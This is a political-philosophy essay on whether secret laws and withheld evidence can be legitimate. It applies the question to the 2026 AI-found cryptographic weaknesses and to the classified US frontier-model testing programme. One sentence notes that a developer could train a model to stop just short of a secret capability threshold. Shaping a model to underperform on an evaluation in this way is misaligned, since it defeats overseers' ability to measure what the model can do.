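Most people accept that a judge may issue a search warrant in secret, since a suspect who knew about it would destroy the evidence. Manes points out that hardly anyone would accept a secret law governing searches. The public knows the limits of the power used under a sealed warrant, but if the law itself is secret, nobody outside can tell what the limits are or whether there are any. The secrecy also extends to every decision officials make under the law, and it keeps people from campaigning for repeal because they cannot read what they would be opposing.

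An election may not help either. Dakota Rudesill, an American legal scholar, explains in Just Security that a new administration has no duty to review the secret law it inherits or publicly take responsibility for it. A secret rule can therefore survive after voters replace the government. A president can also change or cancel the executive's secret law at any time without telling the public.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks that secret law undermines a government's right to rule. If the state denies me knowledge of what it does, he argues, I cannot understand myself "either as in harmony or in dissonance with my polity", and so I can neither consent nor dissent. Nelson (2019) argues in *Secret Law Revisited* that Kutz's moral objection goes beyond the law being hard to find. Few people have read the regulations on grain storage, but a farmer can look them up, whereas the public cannot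 look up a classified directive.

Lon Fuller regarded publication as one of the basic requirements of legality, but in his 1958 debate with the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart he accepted that a legislature might have to hide the full details of a law out of "grim necessity", for example when it pays for research into a new weapon. *The Many Faces of Secrecy* calls his view of secrecy as a rare necessity quaint and hopelessly outdated. US figures support this criticism. In 2016 the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, counted at least 74 Justice Department opinions on national security from 2002 to 2009 that were still classified, and reported that 42 percent of the country's binding agreements with other governments were unpublished. Fuller's weapons law also imposed no rules on anyone outside the government, whereas the Justice Department's opinions bind officials in their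 treatment of other people, including prisoners under interrogation.

One of these opinions shows that a secret rule may have little to do with sensitive facts. For nine months in 2003, the Bush administration followed a classified memorandum on torture. Senator Russ Feingold, in the Los Angeles Times' *Government in secret*, described it as essentially a declaration that the administration could ignore laws passed by Congress. It contained no information that could have harmed national security. The official who had run classification policy from 2002 to 2007 told a Senate hearing that classifying it showed "either profound ignorance of or deep contempt for" the standards. Officials could easily have separated this rule from the facts around it, and hiding it mainly prevented people from objecting to it, though one badly classified memorandum does not prove that such a separation is always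 possible.

### The case for keeping some laws secret

Many laws are not meant for the general public. Fuller himself noted that most modern laws concern particular trades and professions, so it hardly matters if the average citizen has never heard of them. Hart observed that some laws guide only officials. The philosopher Joseph Raz concluded that a secret law can be valid as long as the people who have to apply it know what it requires. Governments also have practical reasons for hiding such laws. Manes notes that publishing a rule may reveal a secret programme or help people get around the rule. If tax inspectors published the exact mix of figures that triggers an audit, dishonest taxpayers would avoid that mix.

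MacIntosh (2018), in *Logically Private Laws*, goes much further. He defends laws that are good only as long as they stay secret, either because their targets would evade them or because the public, which benefits from them, would foolishly demand their repeal. He imagines two countries whose peoples hate each other but whose leaders sign a secret peace treaty while posturing in public, so that everyone enjoys the peace without knowing its source. He also reports that Canada's party leaders have for many years kept a quiet pact to stop anyone from proposing a law restoring capital punishment, because they think such a law would not express what Canadians really want. He answers the fear of abuse by suggesting that elected representatives could oversee secret laws without telling the public.

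The Canadian example is weaker than it looks because only the pact about which bills to block is secret. The law against capital punishment is public, and any voter who dislikes it can campaign against it. The treaty is a better example because the law itself is hidden, but MacIntosh has to assume that the leaders know what is good for their peoples and that the peoples do not. Sensible voters might well accept an unpopular peace if someone explained its advantages. Luban's question about how countries select their leaders also applies here, because nobody outside the leaders' circle can correct them if they are wrong.

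Manes uses five measures to separate tolerable secret laws from the rest. A secret law is worse, he argues, if it greatly affects people outside the government, nobody could have foreseen it, officials will not disclose even its outline, it stays secret for a long time, and very few people know about it. An instruction telling testers to keep dangerous prompts on computers without an internet connection would do well on these measures, since it affects hardly anyone else. A secret score above which the government keeps a model off the market would do badly on the first measure.

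Defenders of full publicity would therefore object to the hypothetical weapons agency described earlier, which published its standard in words but hid the exact failing score. They would have to demand the score too, because it determines which models people may use. They could still let the agency hide the test questions, which, like exam questions, are a means of applying the rule. Their position becomes difficult if publishing the score is itself dangerous. An attacker could use it to estimate how capable the models on sale may be, and a developer could train a model to stop just short of it. These dangers are much smaller than the danger of publishing the answers that made a model fail.

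### Lazar on the duty to explain

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) examines what officials and companies owe people when they exercise power through computer systems. He starts from the claim that power over others always threatens their freedom, their equality and their ability to govern themselves together, even if the powerful use it well. To remove the threat, the right people must hold the power and use it within limits the community has set. But a community cannot enforce those limits unless it can tell whether the powerful are keeping to them. Lazar concludes that governing power is legitimate only if a reasonably competent citizen could find out that the powerful are using it properly and with authority, so the powerful must be able to explain their decisions.

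Lazar illustrates the point about authority with a town that appoints a hundred special litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter that you did not drop. A constable's order would give you a reason to obey, but he cannot show that he is one. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him authority, because authority consists partly in people being able to recognize it.

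Explaining a decision can reveal that the rule behind it is wrong, as Australia's "Robodebt" scandal shows. The government's system sent thousands of people notices to repay welfare benefits, many of them wrongly. A class action later revealed that the system had averaged people's incomes, a method the government had no lawful basis for using. Recipients could see the sum demanded but not the rule that had produced it.

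Lazar argues that officials owe an explanation mainly to the political community as a whole, and only partly to the person a decision affects. Officials therefore need not explain every decision, as long as they can explain how they decide in general. Citizens need to know which rules officials applied, what sort of evidence they relied on, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and who authorized the decision, but they do not need to understand the inner workings of a model. An AI agency could publish nearly all of what they need to know without revealing how to build a weapon.

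Lazar accepts that publicity must sometimes give way to other concerns. In his example, an army that uses AI against an enemy should not explain its decisions to the enemy, but it should explain them to the civilian population's representatives in a secure setting. He insists that the demand for explanation is no weaker in that setting. For evidence such as a dangerous test result, this would mean publishing the rule and showing the result only to representatives.

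The arrangement is reasonable, but it does not fully meet Lazar's original standard, that a competent citizen could find out whether officials were using their power properly. If only representatives see the result, the citizen has to take their word for it, and Sagar's problem returns with different people to trust. Lazar can reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, so a decision based on a secret result is less legitimate than one based on a public result, but not wholly illegitimate.

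Even if an agency makes good decisions, its record cannot fully take the place of an explanation. Patients would prefer a mysterious treatment that works to a well-understood one that works less well, but Lazar answers that doctors can test a treatment in trials, and that doctor and patient usually want the same thing. He contrasts this with a judge who keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts another crime. Nobody will ever know what that defendant would have done if released. An agency that blocks a model is in the same position as the judge, since nobody can observe whether a model that never reaches the public would have done any harm.

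### Whether a democratic right to know creates its own secrets

Dorota Mokrosinska replies to all such demands in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*. The human right to government information that many people endorse is too broad to determine which documents should be released. Mokrosinska borrows Raz's challenge to universal human rights and asks whether Stone Age cave dwellers could have had this one. A defender of the right can answer that they had a more basic right to the information they needed in their circumstances, and that for people under modern governments this includes government information. But she points out that people will still disagree about how much they need. Some will want to know about surveillance programmes, others will also want diplomatic cables or ministers' medical records, and each will say that autonomous citizens need this information.

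Someone has to settle the disagreement, and in a democracy that should be a legislature in which everyone has an equal say. The legislature's decision also determines what officials may keep secret, so Mokrosinska concludes that citizens have no right to information they have authorized their representatives to classify. She also supports this conclusion with an argument about political authority that defenders of official discretion use too.

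Her argument succeeds against anyone who claims a right to see everything. It threatens the demand for public rules less than it first appears to, because she relies on such rules herself. She writes that citizens must know and authorize the rules under which officials make policy, though not the details of the policies. A freedom-of-information law sets out, in a text anyone can read, which documents are open and which are closed. If that text were secret, citizens could not have agreed to the division, and her argument depends on their agreement.

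The harder case is a public statute that lets an agency keep its own criteria secret. People know that the hidden rule exists, so it is a shallow secret, which Mokrosinska's defence covers. She also answers the complaint that a hidden rule cannot guide anyone's behaviour by arguing that some rules, such as instructions to intelligence agents, are meant to guide only officials. A secret threshold for AI models is formally an instruction of this kind. But it also determines what companies may sell and what everyone else may use, and people who cannot read it cannot tell whether it is sensible or whether officials apply it evenly. Mokrosinska's reply therefore answers the objection to secret facts and to secret rules that stay within the government, but not the objection to secret rules that decide what citizens may do.

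The reply also depends on the legislature actually deciding what may be kept secret. Where legislators leave that decision to officials, the right to know covers only what officials are willing to release. Manes finds that US law gives the executive enormous discretion to keep law secret, and that Congress has done almost nothing about it. He wants the courts to reject secret law unless Congress has clearly authorized it, so that legislators who favour a secret threshold would have to vote for one openly and defend their vote. Rudesill's proposals, published by the Scholars Strategy Network (2016), would also require public notice whenever the Justice Department issues a secret opinion, give Congress access to all secret law, and make secret law expire or be declassified automatically after a short period, such as four years. Together, these measures would tell citizens that a secret rule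 exists, who allowed it and when it has to end, though they would not satisfy someone who thinks citizens are owed every rule in full.

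## The view that officials may keep secrets without asking the public first

The first two views make officials wait until the public has either approved a kind of secret or seen the rules in full. On the third view, officials who hold office legitimately may decide for themselves what to keep secret and answer for it later. Its defenders usually appeal to emergencies, but another defence doesn't depend on them. The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska rejects the appeal to emergencies but accepts the other defence, part of which she used in her reply to the argument from a right to know.

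### The argument from authority

*Why states have no right to privacy* (Mokrosinska, 2018) starts from what it means to have authority. When a friend advises you to take another road, you consider whether the advice is good, but when a traffic officer orders you to take it, you have a reason to obey because of who gave the order, even if you think your own route is better. H. L. A. Hart called reasons of this kind "content-independent", and the idea goes back to Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century.

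Democracies particularly need such authority because their citizens disagree about justice but have to live under the same laws. If people obeyed only the laws they thought just, the disagreement would start again with every law. Philosophers such as Thomas Christiano therefore hold that a democratic decision binds citizens because it comes from a procedure that treats them as equals. Someone who voted against a tax still has to pay it. Mokrosinska builds on this in four steps:

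1. A democratic government's decisions bind citizens because of how the government made them, not because of what they contain.
2. Citizens therefore authorize the government's power to decide, and the rules under which it decides, rather than each decision.
3. If the content of a decision does not matter to its authorization, neither does citizens' knowledge of the content.
4. Citizens can therefore authorize a decision whose content the government hides from them.

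Christopher Kutz argued that people who do not know what the state is doing can neither consent nor dissent. She replies that they need to know only a decision's pedigree, meaning which body made it and by what procedure.

The argument is even stronger for restricted evidence than for secret policies. If an agency bars an AI model because of a classified test, everyone can read the ban, and only the reason is secret. Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, adds that an order's validity does not depend on why the authority gave it.

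But the argument does not by itself show that officials may keep secrets, because an order can bind people even when the official who gave it also owed them an explanation. A taxpayer who lost the vote must still pay, but it does not follow that the treasury may refuse to explain what the tax is for. Mokrosinska answers that when the state classifies a file, it orders citizens not to look for its contents, and this order binds them as others do. Her answer is consistent, but it would cover a file that a minister classified to avoid embarrassment as easily as one that protects a cipher, so much depends on the limits she sets.

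### Mokrosinska's limits

Some of the limits concern what a secret policy does. Citizens accept a government's authority for the sake of values like equality, justice and self-government, so a secret policy that violates these values has no authority. Other limits concern procedure. Officials must respect the rule of law, and citizens may specify in which policy areas and under what conditions officials can classify information.

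Mokrosinska also excludes deep secrets. People cannot obey a restriction they have never heard of, so it cannot work as an order. Citizens also cannot demand an account of a programme whose existence they do not suspect. She applies these limits to the prisons the CIA ran in Poland between 2002 and 2004. Polish leaders considered secrecy necessary because they relied on the American alliance for protection against Russia. Mokrosinska says the policy had no democratic authority, both because it was a deep secret and because it concealed the abuse of prisoners.

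Within these limits, officials still have to answer for what they hide. Mokrosinska explains this by contrasting secrecy with privacy. Private matters are nobody else's business, but a stockbroker who has ruined a client cannot tell the client that the lost money is none of his business. Like the stockbroker, a government acts on other people's behalf, so it has no right to privacy against its citizens. Its right to secrecy is more like the right you give a friend when you ask him to hide your birthday party plans from you. He has that right because you gave it to him, and you can take it back.

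Citizens cannot easily check whether a secret decision stays within the limits. Mokrosinska relies on later disclosure and on committees that include opposition members to provide that check. She admits that disclosure often comes too late to put anything right, and that committees working in private also need someone to watch them.

Mokrosinska's argument changes the purpose of Thompson's second-order publicity. For Thompson, it makes up for citizens' ignorance of what is kept secret, so that they can authorize the secrecy and hold officials to account. Mokrosinska thinks that authorization never required that knowledge, so she keeps second-order publicity only for accountability.

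The two views often agree in practice. Both exclude deep secrets, and both expect the public to know the general rules for classification. They differ when officials encounter a new kind of secret that nobody has discussed. Thompson would want open approval for keeping secrets of that kind, whereas Mokrosinska would let officials classify the information under their general powers, as long as the public knows they are doing so. This difference matters more for AI findings, which are often unprecedented, than for the names of spies.

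### The argument from necessity

The older defence of official secrecy is that a state sometimes cannot survive without it. The American writer Gabriel Schoenfeld makes this argument in his 2010 book *Necessary Secrets*, where he calls self-preservation "the most fundamental business of democratic governance". One of his examples is the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War. The public knew nothing about it, and many of its workers did not know what they were making. As Mokrosinska reconstructs his argument, the survival of a democracy is itself a democratic good, and it can outweigh the accountability that citizens lose. Schoenfeld's argument can justify deep secrets, while Mokrosinska's own argument cannot.

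The case for keeping secrets without asking the public first may be even stronger for AI findings that would help attackers than it was for the atomic bomb. A country that stole the bomb's design in 1944 still needed rare materials and enormous factories to build one. Someone who learns how to break a widely used cipher may need only computers to do it, and the method could spread around the world in an afternoon.

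Defenders are much slower. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography until the first half of 2027, a target they brought forward from several years away. Hospitals and waterworks will probably take longer. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, and that hospitals and water treatment plants would be among the targets.

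Some of the damage would be permanent. In its December advisory, which Tsai reproduces, the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. New cryptography can protect future messages, but not those adversaries have already copied. Publishing a practical method for breaking the old cryptography could therefore expose years of medical records and diplomatic cables, however quickly everyone upgraded.

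Even the news that a weakness exists may help an attacker, who can then search for it with more confidence, so asking the public first looks self-defeating. A legislature is unlikely to have debated a kind of discovery that nobody expected, and debating it afterwards would reveal the discovery. An official might reasonably think that people would be appalled to learn he had risked their savings to hold a public hearing.

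However, some of the same facts count against prolonged silence. Two companies found the December weaknesses separately, so somebody else may find them too. The companies pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". Secrecy gains time, but nobody knows how much. If adversaries are storing messages now, everyone who keeps using weak cryptography gives them more to store. Necessity is therefore a good reason to keep the method secret for a long time, but a much weaker reason to keep the existence of the problem secret for long.

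### The threshold objection

Mokrosinska accepts that secrecy may be necessary in an emergency, but she denies that necessity gives officials the authority to impose it. She argues that survival and accountability are different kinds of considerations. Survival is a consequence, and officials can compare policies by how much they contribute to it. Citizens' claim to hold officials to account rests on their equality and their right to govern themselves, and it is supposed to hold whether or not respecting it has good results. Simply weighing that claim against survival would treat accountability as just another benefit.

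Most philosophers who believe in such claims try to solve this problem with a threshold. Officials must respect accountability until doing so would cause grave enough harm, and beyond that point the consequences determine what they should do. Mokrosinska argues that such a threshold will not stay fixed. People disagree about how grave the harm must be, so the state has to decide. When an unforeseen threat appears, officials may conclude that the threshold is too high for it and lower it. They can repeat this reasoning for each new threat until the threshold allows whatever they consider necessary. Mokrosinska concludes that necessity cannot give anyone authority, because authority, unlike mere power, is a right to act within limits, and necessity cannot set those limits.

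An AI agency could expand what it keeps secret in the same way within a few years. It might begin by hiding a method for breaking the ciphers that protect the whole internet. The next year it might hide a flaw in one bank's software, because customers could panic. Later it might hide the failure of a model it had approved, because the news might lead people to ignore its future warnings.

Mokrosinska adapts the argument from the legal philosophers Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon, who applied it to torture. The American constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet makes a similar point about law. He asks readers to list every emergency that would justify suspending the law, and then to imagine one missing from the list. The government can claim that it must suspend the list too because this new emergency is so urgent.

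Governments have stretched such powers. British ministers used a veto that the law reserved for exceptional circumstances to withhold the minutes of cabinet meetings about the invasion of Iraq. The information commissioner warned that disclosures of this kind would "by definition" always count as exceptional. After the 2015 terrorist attack on the Bataclan theatre in Paris, the French government used its emergency powers to ban protests against a climate summit and put climate activists under house arrest.

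These cases show that a threshold can slip, but not that it must. American presidents have let the government keep publishing the intelligence budget total, although the law allows them to withhold it. A president who withheld it would have to explain why to Congress, whereas the British ministers were overruling the official who was meant to check them. A threshold may hold reasonably well if the people who want to cross it do not decide alone where it lies.

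Harel and Sharon also deny that a rule could identify exceptional circumstances in advance, because circumstances that a rule described would no longer be exceptional. That may be true of a danger nobody foresaw, but many emergencies are familiar enough for ordinary rules to cover, such as the rules that allow firefighters to break down doors.

Mokrosinska also raises the objection against Gutmann and Thompson, who let citizens debate whether a secret is necessary. She replies that necessity has no definite limits for citizens to approve. But in Gutmann and Thompson's scheme, the citizens' approval arguably authorizes the secret, not its necessity. Citizens could allow officials to hide a particular kind of weakness for one year without agreeing on a general definition of an emergency.

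### Owen on justification and vindication

Mokrosinska does not condemn every official who hides something in an emergency. She relies on the political philosopher David Owen's distinction between justifying an act and vindicating it. A justification is a set of reasons that someone could give before acting. An act is vindicated afterwards, if people have no reason, all things considered, to regret it despite what was morally bad about it. Vindication does not make the act right in retrospect. Owen has in mind politicians with dirty hands, whose conduct people are glad of but still consider wrong. Mokrosinska had earlier compared a wartime deep secret to breaking into someone's car to take an accident victim to hospital, which is still a break-in despite its good purpose.

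On this account, an official who hides an AI finding because of an emergency cannot claim that necessity gave him the authority to do so. He acts at his own risk and must accept the political community's later judgment of whether he was right. To judge him, the community would need to know what he hid, when he learned of it and how he used the time that secrecy gave him. An official who expects vindication should therefore keep careful records and plan for their release.

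It is less clear who should deliver the verdict. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Mokrosinska asks whether courts should exempt such officials from punishment or the public should judge them, but does not choose. Harel and Sharon favour pardons and similar measures because these mark the act as an exception without creating a rule for the future.

Vindication also depends on luck. Suppose officials in two countries each hide the same weakness for six months. In one country, engineers replace the vulnerable systems before anyone attacks them. In the other, criminals discover the weakness and empty bank accounts that customers could have protected if they had known. The officials had the same information and reasons, but the public would regret only one of the decisions. Vindication is therefore little help to an official who has to decide today. It may even encourage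 an unlucky official to try harder to keep the secret, since he now has a bad result to hide too.

### The December announcement and the attack on HAWK

Both arguments apply to the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, 2026. The companies disclosed that the weaknesses had always existed, but withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods and the exact dates of discovery.

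The US government learned of the weaknesses first. The companies wrote that they had found them "in recent months" and reported them promptly. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the NSA also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The internet company Cloudflare was also briefed. The public first heard on December 2, when the NSA and two other government offices announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They did not name the companies. The Financial Times named them the next day, and the two companies confirmed its report on December 5.

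Before December 2, this was close to a deep secret. Cryptographers might have guessed that AI models would find such weaknesses, but most people had no idea that anyone had found any in the cryptography they were using. By Mokrosinska's own limits, the government therefore had little or no democratic authority to keep the secret then. The public cannot tell how long this period lasted because the companies are withholding the dates. Two weeks of silence while officials checked the mathematics would be easy to excuse, but five months would need a much better explanation.

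From December 2 the secret was shallow, so Mokrosinska's argument could apply to it. But she requires citizens to know a decision's pedigree, and they know very little about the pedigree of this one. The companies described "close consultation on what to disclose and when" without explaining who had the final say. Officials may have had the authority to decide, but if the companies made the decision, her argument does not justify it, because they have no right to rule anyone.

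At most, the companies had what Mokrosinska calls a liberty to conceal, which allowed them to hide information but did not oblige anyone else to stop looking for it. Some experts did look. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) describes one attempt by Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptographic library. Valsorda inferred from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance singled out that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that does not need a quantum computer.

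Necessity supports the companies' decision to withhold their methods better than it supports withholding the names of the algorithms, because people who run vulnerable systems need to know what to replace. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use. The operators could follow this advice without knowing which method had the newly discovered weakness.

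Civilian organizations got less help. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian cryptography standards, published one statement late on December 3. According to Soghoian, the statement named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private disclosures. He worries that people will replace their systems in a panic, which costs more than a planned change and can stop important services from working.

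Outsiders cannot tell from official reassurances how necessary the secrecy was. Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technical officer, said that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. That could mean the attack is still impractical, in which case publishing it would do less harm. It could also mean the attack already works and is harmless only because so few people know it, in which case the public is safe only until somebody else discovers it. Outsiders also cannot yet judge whether the secrecy was justified in hindsight, since this depends on how long it lasted, whether anyone exploited the weaknesses in the meantime, and whether an earlier warning would have made organizations act sooner.

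Anthropic had handled its attack on HAWK differently. On July 28, it named the signature scheme, described the attack and identified Claude Mythos Preview as the model that had helped find it. HAWK was not yet in use, and the company said its findings affected no production systems. Publishing the attack therefore put no users in danger, and it warned people who might have adopted the scheme. PostQuantum.com reported in September that HAWK's designers had withdrawn the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack.

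Publication also let outsiders check the result. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that a full attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify. Researchers can share the code and let anyone see whether it recovers keys and produces valid signatures. Nobody outside the small group with access can check the December weaknesses this way. Everyone else has to rely on people like Whitehouse, whose agency learned of the weaknesses from the NSA.

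The contrast makes the claim of necessity more believable. A company that kept secrets mainly to protect its methods or reputation would have had less reason to publish the attack on HAWK. On November 30, Anthropic also published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, which outside cryptographers judged did not threaten cryptography in use. The company appears to decide whether to publish an attack based on whether it might endanger anyone.

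But this also weakens the claim that there was no time to ask the public. A rule that researchers may hide an attack while many people rely on the vulnerable system, and should otherwise publish it, can be made public without helping anyone break a cipher. By July it was foreseeable that a model might soon find a weakness in a system people actually used. Even if the method had to stay secret, Congress could have debated a public rule on who should decide what to hide, how long they could hide it and whom they had to tell.

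### Whether an announcement can authorize a secret

The December announcements told people that companies and officials were hiding something. This notice was useful because it let organizations start replacing old cryptography and let journalists and legislators ask what went wrong. But authorization requires that somebody with the right to refuse has a chance to do so. The government and the companies announced the secret after they had agreed on what to disclose, and they did not ask anyone for permission in the announcements. People learned on a Wednesday that the weaknesses existed, and their failure to object before the weekend was not consent.

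Officials might still have had permission under an older rule. The most likely candidate is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the US government decides whether to tell the public about security flaws it finds. Soghoian thinks this process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The NSA and its partners also cited Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed in June to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. But that order does not show that the public agreed to let anyone hide flaws in the old cryptography.

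The announcements therefore met Mokrosinska's demand that people know a secret exists, but not Thompson's demand that they or their representatives openly approve secrets of that kind. Readers persuaded by Mokrosinska's argument may think that notice was enough, at least from December 2 onwards. They should still want to know who made the decision, because her argument depends on where the decision came from.

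The NSA, which employs many mathematicians to break codes, may also have known about the weaknesses before the announcements and kept them secret. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether it did. If it had found them earlier and kept them to exploit, he argues, the government could have avoided the rushed and expensive upgrade now beginning. He wants people from outside the intelligence and national security agencies to take part in decisions to keep such vulnerabilities secret.

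## Whether the public authorized the secret US testing of frontier models in 2026

The government's new programme for testing frontier models is a better case for judging whether Americans have consented to secrecy about AI risk than the cryptographic weaknesses are. Officials could argue that the weaknesses took them by surprise and left no time to ask the public about secrecy. They had more time with the testing programme, which President Trump announced in June 2026, before officials had written its rules. He made part of it classified in the same document.

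### From the June order to the unpublished framework

By May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, had already completed more than 40 model evaluations, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). Some were of unreleased models. That month CAISI announced new agreements with developers. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), said these would support testing in classified environments. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the government's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public transparency about the tests either.

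Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating company can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, the organizations that may use it before its general release. The company and the government choose those partners together. Trump added that this part of the order did not authorize a mandatory licence for new models.

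A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). CAISI would go on testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

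On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a compulsory directive under an export-control power that nobody had used before to control access to an AI model. The fullest account comes from Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the nonprofit's lawsuit for records of the programme. Within ninety minutes, the public lost access worldwide to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government then let a limited set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, but published neither their names nor its reasons for choosing them. It lifted the controls on June 30.

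A White House official told reporters on August 3 that the framework was complete, but would not describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Officials went through it with selected companies the next day, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that they did not intend to publish it. It was still unpublished when CBS News returned to the story on September 10, and there has been no sign of its release since.

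The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page explains that on September 29 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its remit includes leading unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

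The halt to its publications was shorter or narrower than it first seemed. In July, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The same month, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a study of another Chinese model. But all the assessments of particular models that NIST lists since the halt cover Chinese models. The last few before the halt did too, so it is hard to tell how much difference the instruction made.

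### What is classified and what is only withheld

Trump openly classified the benchmarking process but not the framework, and nothing in his order tells officials to hide the framework. The White House official quoted by Axios acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. The table sorts the programme into the five layers of secrecy.

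| Layer | What the public can see | What officials hide | Classified or only withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| That testing takes place | The order announces the programme, and some companies have confirmed reviews | Which companies take part, and which models are under review | Withheld |
| The rule for what is withheld | The benchmarking is classified, and officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The framework's terms on confidentiality and nondisclosure | Withheld |
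| Criteria and thresholds | The benchmark concerns cyber capabilities, and the NSA director decides which models are covered | The benchmark and threshold, the framework's own definition of a covered model, and the criteria for choosing trusted partners | Benchmark and threshold classified, the rest withheld |
| Results | CAISI's assessments of some Chinese models | Which US models have passed the threshold, and how they scored | Probably classified |
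| Methods | CAISI's general guidance on testing | How the government runs the classified benchmark | Classified |

Leaks have made some of the missing details public. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, citing people briefed on the August meetings, reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. Models under review would stay in high-security environments, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used them.

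If those reports are accurate, officials made important decisions after the order came out. The order concerns cyber capabilities, but "national security risks" could include much more, such as help with biological weapons. The order also has no exception for open models, so someone who read it in June and approved of it could not have known that officials would leave out the open Chinese models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) says these models worry Washington most.

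There may be good reasons for the exclusion. A Chinese developer is unlikely to volunteer for an American security review, and no government can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But sensible people could disagree about the exclusion and debate it in public without helping an attacker. Pozen's problem of specification applies here too, because officials can treat almost any later choice as a detail of the policy they announced.

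### How the three views judge each part

The classified benchmark comes fairly close to meeting Gutmann and Thompson's criterion. Trump announced that it would exist, what it would measure and who would apply it, and he kept only its contents secret. But he did not explain in the order why the process had to be classified, and he set no date for reviewing that decision. No one outside the executive branch approved the order.

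The framework does much worse because officials have hidden the policy itself, not just its details. People know that there is a procedure for reviewing models and choosing trusted partners, but they cannot judge it because they are not allowed to read it. The instruction to CAISI does worst of all because it is the kind of secrecy about secrecy that Thompson's second-order publicity is meant to prevent. The administration did not announce that it was restricting the centre's reports, and people learned of the restriction only because somebody told a newspaper.

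Anyone who thinks citizens are entitled to see the rules in full would also reject the secret threshold, because it determines which models the government asks to examine first. James Sanders, who helped annotate the order for the Center for a New American Security (2026), a Washington think tank, calls the classified process "unusual". He says evaluators often keep their questions secret but routinely publish results and methods, even for cyber risks.

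Sanders also explains that a fixed threshold will cover a growing share of models as more developers learn to build capable ones, while a rising threshold will cover only the most advanced. A classified process gives the government more freedom to choose between the two, and outsiders have to trust it to choose well. Jake Taylor, the founding director of CAISI, argued in an August essay for public, standardized testing tools. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026) summarizes his view as being that the value of trusted and independent standards outweighs any risk from disclosing them.

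Mokrosinska's argument supports the benchmark more than the framework, because people know more about the benchmark's pedigree. They know that it exists, that a president ordered it and that the NSA director applies it. Officials from several agencies will carry out the framework's reviews, and Protect Democracy says the government has never identified a law that authorizes the reviews.

Her argument about the right to know makes the framework look even worse, because it leaves the legislature to decide what officials may keep secret. Congress already requires agencies, under freedom-of-information law, to release their records unless an exemption applies. Parts of the framework may be exempt, for example if they contain a company's trade secrets, but a general preference for not broadcasting things is not an exemption. Readers who follow either Mokrosinska or Gutmann and Thompson should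 therefore find the classified benchmark easier to accept than the unclassified framework.

The June 12 directive had a different source of authority, the export control laws that Congress had passed. Mokrosinska could say that the directive was binding even if its reasons were secret. But legislators who vote for export controls do not obviously agree that officials may use them to stop people everywhere, Americans included, from using a commercial AI model. The defence works only if one describes the power legislators approved in very general terms. For those who want public rules, the main problem is that outsiders had no published standard to check the decision against. El-Mallawany cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argued that any such power needs meaningful standards and a defined process. He noted that even Anthropic's chief executive had called for such a power, if it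 rested on "third-party assessment" and included protection against political favouritism.

### Whether an executive order counts as public authorization

Supporters of the order can reasonably argue that it gives the testing public authorization. The whole country elects the president, who is accountable for what he signs. The order has been public since June, so journalists and legislators could read it and object. Congress could pass a law to end the programme, and the Congressional Research Service explained the order to members of Congress within six weeks.

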